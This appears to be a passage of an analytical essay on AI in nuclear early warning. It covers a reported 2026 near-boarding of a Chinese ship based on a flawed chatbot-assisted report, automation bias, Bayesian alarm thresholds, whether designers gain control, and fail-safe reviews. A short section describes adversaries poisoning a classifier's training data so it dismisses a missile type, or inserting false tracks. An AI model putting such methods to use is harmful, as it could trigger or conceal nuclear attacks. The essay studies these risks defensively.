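*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes a case in which officials checked an AI-assisted report very late. The report, which circulated during the war with Iran that spring, claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship. This was not a nuclear launch decision, and the account depends on four anonymous sources. US Central Command, which is responsible for the region, did not immediately comment (*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, The Straits Times, 2026).

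Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report. Officials examined the report closely only after armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air. They discovered the mistake and called off the operation. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

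One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war". That is one person's judgment of how China would have responded, but boarding a Chinese ship because of a false report would have been serious in any case.

None of these accounts mentions a deadline of minutes. The report had time to circulate, and the military had time to plan an operation and launch aircraft, so the case does not support No check. The officials apparently could have checked much earlier but did not. A president given an extra ten minutes might similarly spend them discussing how to respond instead of asking whether the warning was true.

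Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias, but he acknowledges that CNN's report does not establish exactly how the analyst used AI or how officials found the error. The label is premature because the analyst may not have had any contrary evidence to ignore. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

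The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Officers in June 1980 could see that an alarming number had no sensor data behind it, but a reader of the ship report saw a familiar format that decision-makers usually treat as reliable. Experts quoted by CNN said the government had no single standard for verifying information from such tools, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. SAC's rule after June 1980 suggests that a second person should compare the main claim of an AI-assisted report with the original source before anyone acts on it.

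### Whether automation buys time

Automation can also give people more time to check a warning. In the early 1960s, American radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. Infrared satellites later raised this to between 25 and 30 minutes, a larger gain than any change in the president's briefing could have produced. Missiles launched from submarines were an exception.

Faster processing can also help. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that automation, used properly, could give leaders more time in a crisis by speeding up both the analysis of information and the transmission of their orders. Small gains matter most when time is short. If software cut the delay before the president's briefing from five minutes to two in the earlier example, a president with a 15-minute warning would have eight minutes to decide instead of five, and one with a ten-minute warning would have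 three instead of none.

Better filtering would give officers fewer routine cases, so they could examine the doubtful ones more carefully. In the first half of 1980, NORAD and the other command posts held 2,228 conferences about sensor data, roughly 12 a day, and only 69 of them concerned possible threats. Filtering would also reduce the number of false warnings that reach leaders. Halving the number that reached a president would halve the risk of a mistaken launch, provided the president remained equally good at rejecting them.

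Filtering out false warnings might make a president less likely to catch those that remain, because people often trust a system more when it rarely fails. If filtering halved the number of false warnings but the share the president caught fell from 75 to 50 percent, the risk of a mistaken launch would stay the same. If the share fell by less, filtering would still reduce the risk, even if it encouraged some automation bias.

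Depp and Scharre add that AI could make a country's retaliatory forces more resilient, which would strengthen deterrence. It could also indirectly give a president more time to decide, since a president who expects those forces to survive has less reason to hurry. They think that keeping a human in the loop would secure these benefits only with suitable displays and proper training.

The main objection is that armed forces will use the time they save to act faster. There is some evidence for this in conventional war. Ynetnews reports that the American military is adopting AI partly to make decisions faster, for fear of falling behind China. According to Keating, an AI command system called Maven helped American forces strike 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One strike hit a school and killed more than 150 people, probably because someone had given the system outdated data.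 Maven's role in that strike is still unclear, but the military evidently used much of the system's speed to hit more targets.

The objection is weaker for nuclear warning, because the flight time of the enemy's missiles sets the deadline, and faster American computers do not shorten that time. The president will keep the minutes the computers save unless an adversary deploys faster or closer weapons, or American planners add new steps to the procedure.

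Planners can also respond to longer warning by adopting a policy that depends on it. After satellites lengthened the warning of an attack, launch under attack became part of American war planning in the late 1970s. A president with only 15 minutes would have found that option much harder to use. This sequence does not prove that longer warning caused the change, but extra time can make it possible to launch sooner as well as to check more carefully.

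The time software can save is also limited, because radars cannot confirm a satellite's report until the missiles come into view. Before then, a quicker briefing mainly gives the president more time to think about a single sensor's report. The extra minutes are most useful later, when officers have both satellite and radar data and can spend the time comparing them.

### If the leader can wait

The deadline in No check comes largely from the policy of launch under attack. A president willing to wait out the attack can make the most conclusive check, which is to find out whether anything has exploded. On 3 June 1980, when the Pentagon's display showed that 220 missiles had already landed, a telephone call to almost any of their supposed targets would have shown that the display was wrong.

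Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, argues that launch under attack weakened earlier safeguards, including confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. The policy matters so much because waiting can expose errors that faster or more careful analysis would miss:

| Source of the false warning | Could direct sensor data expose it? | Could a second kind of sensor expose it? | Could waiting expose it? |
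|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data in the warning computer (1979) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty chip in the message equipment (1980) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One sensor mistakes a natural event for an attack | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Fusion model misreads both sensors | Perhaps, if officers can see the raw tracks | Not if they see only the model's output | Yes |

To be sure of the last column, a leader would need reports that did not come through the warning network. NORAD's computers also processed reports of nuclear explosions, so a computer fault could in principle have produced false reports of explosions as well as of missiles.

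If the attack is real, waiting could mean losing more than the land-based missiles. Hart and Goldwater noted that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the warning sensors and command posts on the ground, leaving the country dependent on those that survived, mainly airborne ones. A president might be killed before giving an order, or survive without a way to send one.

Some precautions make it safer for a president to wait, without committing anyone to a launch. SAC started its bombers' engines in June 1980 and later shut them down, and an airborne command post can take off and return. Hart and Goldwater considered the order to the bomber crews prudent for this reason. However, an adversary who sees such measures may think an attack is coming.

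The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a riskier way to give its leaders more time to decide. The system reportedly uses sensors to detect whether a nuclear attack has taken place. If someone has activated it and senior commanders then fail to respond, it gives a relatively junior officer the authority to launch. Depp and Scharre explain that leaders could in theory wait longer, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. But with such a system, an accident could make nuclear war more likely, and they urge the United States to promise never to build one.

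How much time leaders have to check a warning varies between countries. A state whose forces might not survive a first strike has the strongest reason to launch quickly, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that such states are also the most likely to accept risky forms of automation. The United States can rely on its submarines to retaliate, so much of the time pressure on its president comes from the choice to keep the option of launching land-based missiles before they are hit. A president could give up that option in advance or decide during an alarm to wait. Waiting until an alarm to decide would be harder, because officers would be warning that the missiles were about to be lost, and the president would have only minutes to reject a plan made years before.

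## Whether control passes to system designers

The argument's fourth premise, Transfer, is that whoever determines what the warning system reports thereby settles the launch decision. If this is right, the people with the most control over a nuclear launch may be engineers and officials who finished their work years earlier.

"Designers" here means everyone who determines how the system behaves, including the engineers who write the software, the officials who set its requirements and the officers who adjust it in service.

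### Choices that shape a warning

Agahi thinks advances in AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. Designers have to decide how each of those steps works long before any alarm.

System designers choose the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, warns that the software could fail in a nuclear conflict because of the lack of real data from such conflicts. Designers therefore train it on simulated attacks, and the people who write those simulations decide what the software will recognize as an attack. If every simulated attack involved hundreds of missiles, the software might classify an attack with five as a false alarm.

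System designers also choose the categories that software uses to classify tracks. If the only categories are "missile" and "harmless", the software must put doubtful tracks in one or the other. A category for unresolved tracks would let officers see that the evidence was weak. A category can also be too broad, as the Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was in 2003. Designers also decide whether officers still see tracks that the software rates as doubtful.

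Designers also decide how a system expresses confidence. In 1960, a radar in Greenland mistook the moon for a missile attack. It gave a 99.9 percent probability of an attack, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian news report on an article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando. A program can weigh only the explanations its designers gave it. If the radar's designers left out the moon, 99.9 percent could mean at most that missiles explained the radar returns far better than the other causes they had included.

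Even with a complete list, a confidence score can mislead because of the mix of examples used in training. Suppose engineers train a classifier on recordings, half of simulated attacks and half of ordinary events. If it learns well, a score of 99 percent means the evidence is 99 times as probable during an attack as at other times. The true chance of attack would also be 99 percent if attacks made up half of all events. But if the probability of attack before consulting the detector is 1 in 100,000, the same evidence raises it to only about 1 in 1,000. The engineers could correct the score by building in a realistic prior, but the number on the president's screen would then depend on their estimate of how likely an attack was.

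The screen can also affect which options a president considers. If it lists four strike options and leaves out waiting, a hurried president may never think of waiting. The screen could instead show the warning alongside its most plausible innocent explanations, such as a test launch or a sensor fault.

### The threshold rule

The decision threshold is the choice that most clearly involves a value judgment. Let *p* again be the prior probability of an attack. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is during an attack than without one. Let *C*<sub>F</sub> be the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>M</sub> the cost of a missed attack, and suppose correct outcomes have zero cost.

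By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after the evidence arrives are *L* × *p* / (1 − *p*). Staying silent risks a missed attack, and reporting risks a false alarm. Reporting has the lower expected cost if

(probability of attack) × *C*<sub>M</sub> > (probability of no attack) × *C*<sub>F</sub>,

which is the same as saying that the odds of an attack exceed *C*<sub>F</sub> / *C*<sub>M</sub>. Putting in the odds from Bayes' rule and rearranging gives the threshold rule. The system should report an attack when

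*L* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*C*<sub>F</sub> / *C*<sub>M</sub>).

If *p* is 1 in 100,000 and a missed attack is as bad as a false alarm, the evidence must be about 100,000 times as probable during an attack as without one. If a missed attack is 100 times worse, a ratio of about 1,000 is enough. Sensor tests can help engineers estimate *L*, but engineers cannot use any test to determine how much worse one error is than the other.

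The table applies the rule to the illustrative detector used earlier, which has a sensitivity of about 6. The calculation assumes that the detector's readings follow normal distributions and that each of 78,000 tracks a year is a chance for a false alarm.

| Designers' view of the two errors | Likelihood ratio required | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed attack is 100 times worse | 1,000 | 3% | One every 10 months |
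| They are equally bad | 100,000 | 13% | One every 31 years |
| A false alarm is 1,000 times worse | 100 million | 51% | One every 20,000 years |

The sensors are identical in all three rows. Real readings probably do not follow normal distributions that far into the extremes, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the differences.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. If officers check the alarm against other sensors, a false one may take only a few minutes of their time, so a low threshold makes sense. But if a president launches because of it, millions of people could die. Designers therefore can't set the threshold well without predicting how people will respond. With a threshold of 1,000, the weakest evidence that triggers an alarm implies about a 1 percent chance of attack. That is high enough to justify waking the duty officers but far too low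 to justify a launch, so an alarm meant for officers could be dangerous if it reached a president without explanation.

The right threshold also changes with the prior probability of an attack. In a crisis where that probability is 1 in 100, the required ratio would be only 99 if a false alarm and a missed attack were equally bad. Software that made this adjustment would produce false alarms more than 180 times as often as under the peacetime setting. A president who did not know about the adjustment might then count the crisis twice, because it would have lowered the threshold and would also make the alarm seem more believable.

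### Theories about power over information

Organisation theorists described this kind of influence long before anyone applied machine learning to missile warning. March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, call one form of it "uncertainty absorption", in which someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. Recipients have little means of judging whether the conclusion is right, so whoever drew it gains influence over what they do. A warning computer absorbs uncertainty in this way if it reports "attack, high confidence" without passing on the radar returns.

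Perrow (1973), in *The short and glorious history of organizational theory*, draws on March and Simon's work to argue that managers can control people without giving orders, by setting the premises of their decisions. This works because people have limited time, information and powers of reasoning, and tend to take the first acceptable option. A company can change its sales bonus, for example, to move staff from chasing volume to looking after steady customers. An organisation's vocabulary can have a similar effect by drawing attention to some kinds of information and screening out others. Perrow adds that what seems to be a subordinate's decision may only reflect a superior's change to the alternatives.

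A president with ten minutes and a short list of options is in a similar position, with two important differences. The managers in Perrow's account want a particular result and can adjust the premises until they get it, while most designers of warning software have no particular launch decision in mind and will never see how a president responds to their work. The designers are also several levels below the president, who could order them to change the software.

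Public administration offers the closest precedent. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed the Dutch office that awarded student grants. Officials there once had wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and one head of department refused grants to students he saw arriving by car. The office began using computers in the mid-1960s and automated more of the assessment each decade. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision.

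Bovens and Zouridis conclude that discretion had moved to the system designers, legal staff and computer experts who turned the law into algorithms. These people had to define vague terms and decide how the parts of the process fitted together. For example, they wrote one interpretation of the travel expense rules into the software, which then applied it to everyone.

An administrative court later rejected that interpretation, which shows how much the Dutch case differs from nuclear launch. The grants office handled thousands of similar applications under detailed rules, so its mistakes recurred, students could object, and judges could order a correction. Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to offices of this kind. Missile-warning crews do comparable work, sorting thousands of tracks a month, and discretion over what counts as a possible missile has probably moved from them to the people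 who build their software. The theory gives much weaker support for extending this claim to a launch decision, which no president has yet had to make.

A follow-up study complicates the claim even for routine work. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that the shift had continued, with computers deciding 77 percent of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90 percent of income tax returns. The officials had lost their discretion, but programmers had added to the old software for so many years that even computer experts could not isolate its decision rules, and no designer could have fully explained them. The paper also cites Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that frontline staff in such offices kept some freedom of interpretation, which computers concealed but did not remove.

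### The claim in writing about nuclear command

Writers on nuclear command often argue that controlling the final decision is not enough, but they rarely claim that designers gain the control a leader loses. Erin Dumbacher wants policymakers and system designers to be careful about the role of machines in the early stages of nuclear decisions, according to *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света*, Dnes.bg's Bulgarian summary of her *Foreign Affairs* article. She argues that people must keep control of the warning systems as well as the final decision. As summarized, her argument gives designers a serious responsibility but does not imply that they control a launch.

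*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, a September 2026 article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American group that works to reduce nuclear risks, questions what meaningful human control can amount to when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that using AI to combine many data sources "may create false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Both warnings support the weaker conclusion that a leader can keep formal authority but lose effective control. The claim that control passes to system designers is stronger and needs a separate argument.

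### Rules and particular cases

An engineer who set a threshold years ago has no more control over a present alarm, by the test of effective control, than an ill-informed leader does. Defenders of Transfer can reply that people often control things by setting rules. A legislature that lowers the speed limit changes how fast people drive without watching any particular car, and it can change the limit again after studying the accident figures. Designers have this kind of control over everyday false tracks, because there are thousands of them and a bad setting soon becomes apparent. They have much less control over the response to a nuclear attack, since they have never observed one and might have no chance to correct a mistake.

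Their influence could still be greater than the leader's. In the earlier table, rating a missed attack 100 times worse than a false alarm, rather than equally bad, makes false alarms about 37 times as common. If officers passed the same share of false alarms to the president in either case, a president who caught 75 percent of them under the stricter setting would have to catch 99.3 percent under the looser one to keep the risk of a mistaken launch the same. No group in the experiments on automation bias came close to that rate.

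The claim that control passes to system designers is more convincing when software suppresses warning of a real attack. A president can reject a false alarm, but if no warning arrives, the software's detection threshold alone determines that the president does nothing until the first explosions. Even in that case, the engineer who set the threshold did not choose to conceal that particular attack.

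Designers would have real control if they could alter the system during a crisis. An engineer who lowered the threshold then, or a saboteur who inserted a false track, would be intervening in that particular case. Frequent software updates make this more likely. Zouridis and colleagues describe how a small group of developers at the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines regularly proposes changes to a system already in use. A warning centre that worked this way would need to strictly limit who could change the software during an alert but still let technicians bypass a faulty part.

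### Requirements, tests and many contributors

Software engineers work under supervision. Military officials write the requirements, testers look for faults, and a unit must accept the product before using it. The Defense Innovation Unit's 2026 solicitation, for example, required confidence scores and set a time limit for displaying results. On this view, the armed forces keep control and the engineers only carry out their wishes.

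These constraints are real, but they can leave much of a program's behaviour undetermined. Suppose two programs both recognise 99 percent of test launches and produce equally few false alarms, but one relies mainly on the brightness of a missile's exhaust and the other on its speed. Both would pass the same acceptance test, yet they would give different results for a new missile with an unusually dim exhaust. The officials who accepted either program would not have chosen how it treated that missile.

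Approval can also be mostly formal. Zouridis and colleagues note that ministers or senior managers must still approve each new application that software engineers propose. But at the traffic-fines agency, developers with no formal power to decide steered much of the software's development. Officials who approve a warning system can therefore have more formal authority than effective control, as can the leader who uses it.

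It is also hard to say who would have gained control, because so many people contribute. Under the threshold rule, an intelligence analyst who raises the estimate of *p* from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the threshold about tenfold. A general who decides that a missed attack is ten times worse than previously thought has the same effect. If both do this, the threshold falls about a hundredfold, possibly without either wanting that or knowing what the other had done.

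### Behaviour that nobody chose

If a hand-written rule fails, investigators may be able to find the person who wrote it. Machine learning makes this harder because the program adjusts its own internal settings to fit training examples. Engineers choose the examples and the measure of success, but they may not foresee what the program will do with an unfamiliar track.

A threshold can even reflect a value judgment that nobody holds. Suppose the classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary events reports an attack whenever its score passes 50 percent. Its threshold is then a likelihood ratio of 1. With a prior of 1 in 100,000, this would be right under the threshold rule only if a missed attack were about 100,000 times worse than a false alarm. The threshold would have come from a default setting and the mix of training examples, and the engineers might never have considered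 how the two errors compare.

A mistake that large would make the illustrative detector raise about two false alarms a week, so engineers would soon notice it. A smaller mistake could go unnoticed for years, especially if it affected only tracks that appear in a crisis. If such a mistake led to a launch, the leader would have lost control, but no designer would have gained it.

### What an adversary could gain

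An adversary who deceives the warning system may have a better claim to control than the system's designers, because the adversary knows whether an attack is real and acts on the particular case. It might disguise a missile so that the evidence stays below the threshold, or break into the network and alter the data. The Arms Control Association also warns of data poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with a system's training data. The adversary could teach a classifier to dismiss a particular kind of missile, then launch that kind.

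Control gained this way would still be uncertain. A country planning a surprise attack has a reason to suppress a warning, but faking its own attack would invite retaliation. A false alarm would better suit a third party that wanted two other countries to fight. In Dumbacher's example, a deepfake (a realistic fake video or recording) persuades a leader that an adversary is about to strike first. The deception would also have to remain convincing despite all other evidence, including data from sensors the deceiver had not compromised. Designers affect how likely this is when they decide how many sources pass through the same software.

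The claim that control passes to system designers is therefore not true in general. Designers can greatly influence which errors a leader faces and how often, but they usually do not determine what happens in a particular alarm. Someone who can change the data or software during the crisis might determine it, and so might a threshold that hides an attack. In most other cases, the control that a leader loses disappears, which supports the weaker conclusion that leaders lose control but not the stronger one that designers gain it.

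### Blame without control

After an accident, people tend to look for whoever was in charge. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

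The battalion officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown may be an example. A president who launched because of a false alarm would be an even more obvious target for blame, because everyone would know who had given the order, while few people would know that someone had chosen the threshold, or who it was.

Designers can deserve blame without having had control either, as an engineer would who chose a threshold carelessly.

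Who gets blamed for errors also affects how people design systems. A contractor may expect severe criticism if its software misses a missile, but little if the software raises a false alarm that a human fails to reject. That would give the contractor a reason to set a low alarm threshold and rely on operators to reject the false alarms. Holding designers answerable for false alarms could weaken this incentive, but it could also encourage them to suppress too many tracks unless someone measured both false alarms and missed missiles.

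### Governing the design

A government can influence these choices because people make them in calm conditions, with months to think. Bovens and Zouridis treat system builders' discretion mainly as a matter for political control, since the builders are in effect drafting rules. The threshold is well suited to such control. The president, or a senior official acting for the president, could decide how many false alarms the country should tolerate to miss fewer attacks.

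A president could not usefully approve a likelihood ratio of 100,000. A choice like the one in the earlier table, with missed attacks in one column and false alarms in another, would be easier to understand. The president would have to approve both the estimate of *p* and the judgment of how bad each kind of error would be, because designers could cancel a political decision about the errors by changing their estimate of *p*. Each new president would need to renew the approval or inherit a rule chosen by someone else.

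The public could not know the exact threshold, because an adversary who learned it could try to stay below it. But a president, and perhaps a few members of Congress, could review it in private. A more serious objection than secrecy is that a president might choose badly. An impatient president could demand a system that never missed an attack, and engineers might have better judgment. Even so, someone who answers to voters should decide whether a missed attack or a false alarm is worse, and engineers can still insist on showing the likely consequences of each choice.

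Political approval would give a president control over the rule but would not help the president recognise a particular false alarm. To help with that, designers should make the system show the strength of the evidence as well as its verdict, so that officers and leaders can apply a stricter standard to a launch than to an alert. Higgins recommends that decision-makers always be able to check an AI system's conclusions against independent sources, and that early warning still work if the AI fails or becomes unavailable. The second recommendation would also protect officers' ability to work without the software, but only if they practised doing so.

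Independent testing could reveal choices that the designers did not know they had made. Testers with no stake in the contract could vary the mix of attacks and ordinary events, try missiles absent from the training data, and check whether the software is right nine times in ten when it gives a score of 90 percent. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for military officials to report regularly on their use of AI tools in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Such audits could examine in great detail how the software handles ordinary tracks. They would reveal much less about how it would handle a nuclear crisis, because no current model or simulation can capture the whole command system during one, as the Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes. That paper describes exercises and war games as crucial but insufficient.

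The broadest proposal is the fail-safe review, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct reviews that take account of AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. The organisation thinks all three assumptions may now be false.

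A review of this kind is well suited to finding choices scattered across the system. A test of one program may not reveal that two supposedly separate warnings depend on the same data, or that the analyst's prior and the general's weighting of possible errors together produce a threshold nobody wanted. Reviewers who can examine the whole network could find both problems. They should also judge each use of AI by its effects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* suggests, for example, that better early warning could be stabilising, while software that tracks other countries' nuclear forces could be destabilising.

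The reviews would face practical problems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative itself says that the people who build the most advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expert, with security clearances and enough independence to criticise the programs they examined. Commercial firms develop much of the technology outside direct government control, so reviewers might need information that a company did not want to disclose.

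Software can also change between reviews. A finding that one version was safe would be weak evidence about a version trained on new data a year later. The government could require a smaller review whenever designers changed the training data, the threshold, the categories or the treatment of rejected tracks, but not for routine repairs. It would then have a record of who approved each change and why, which the Dutch experts could not reconstruct for their own software.
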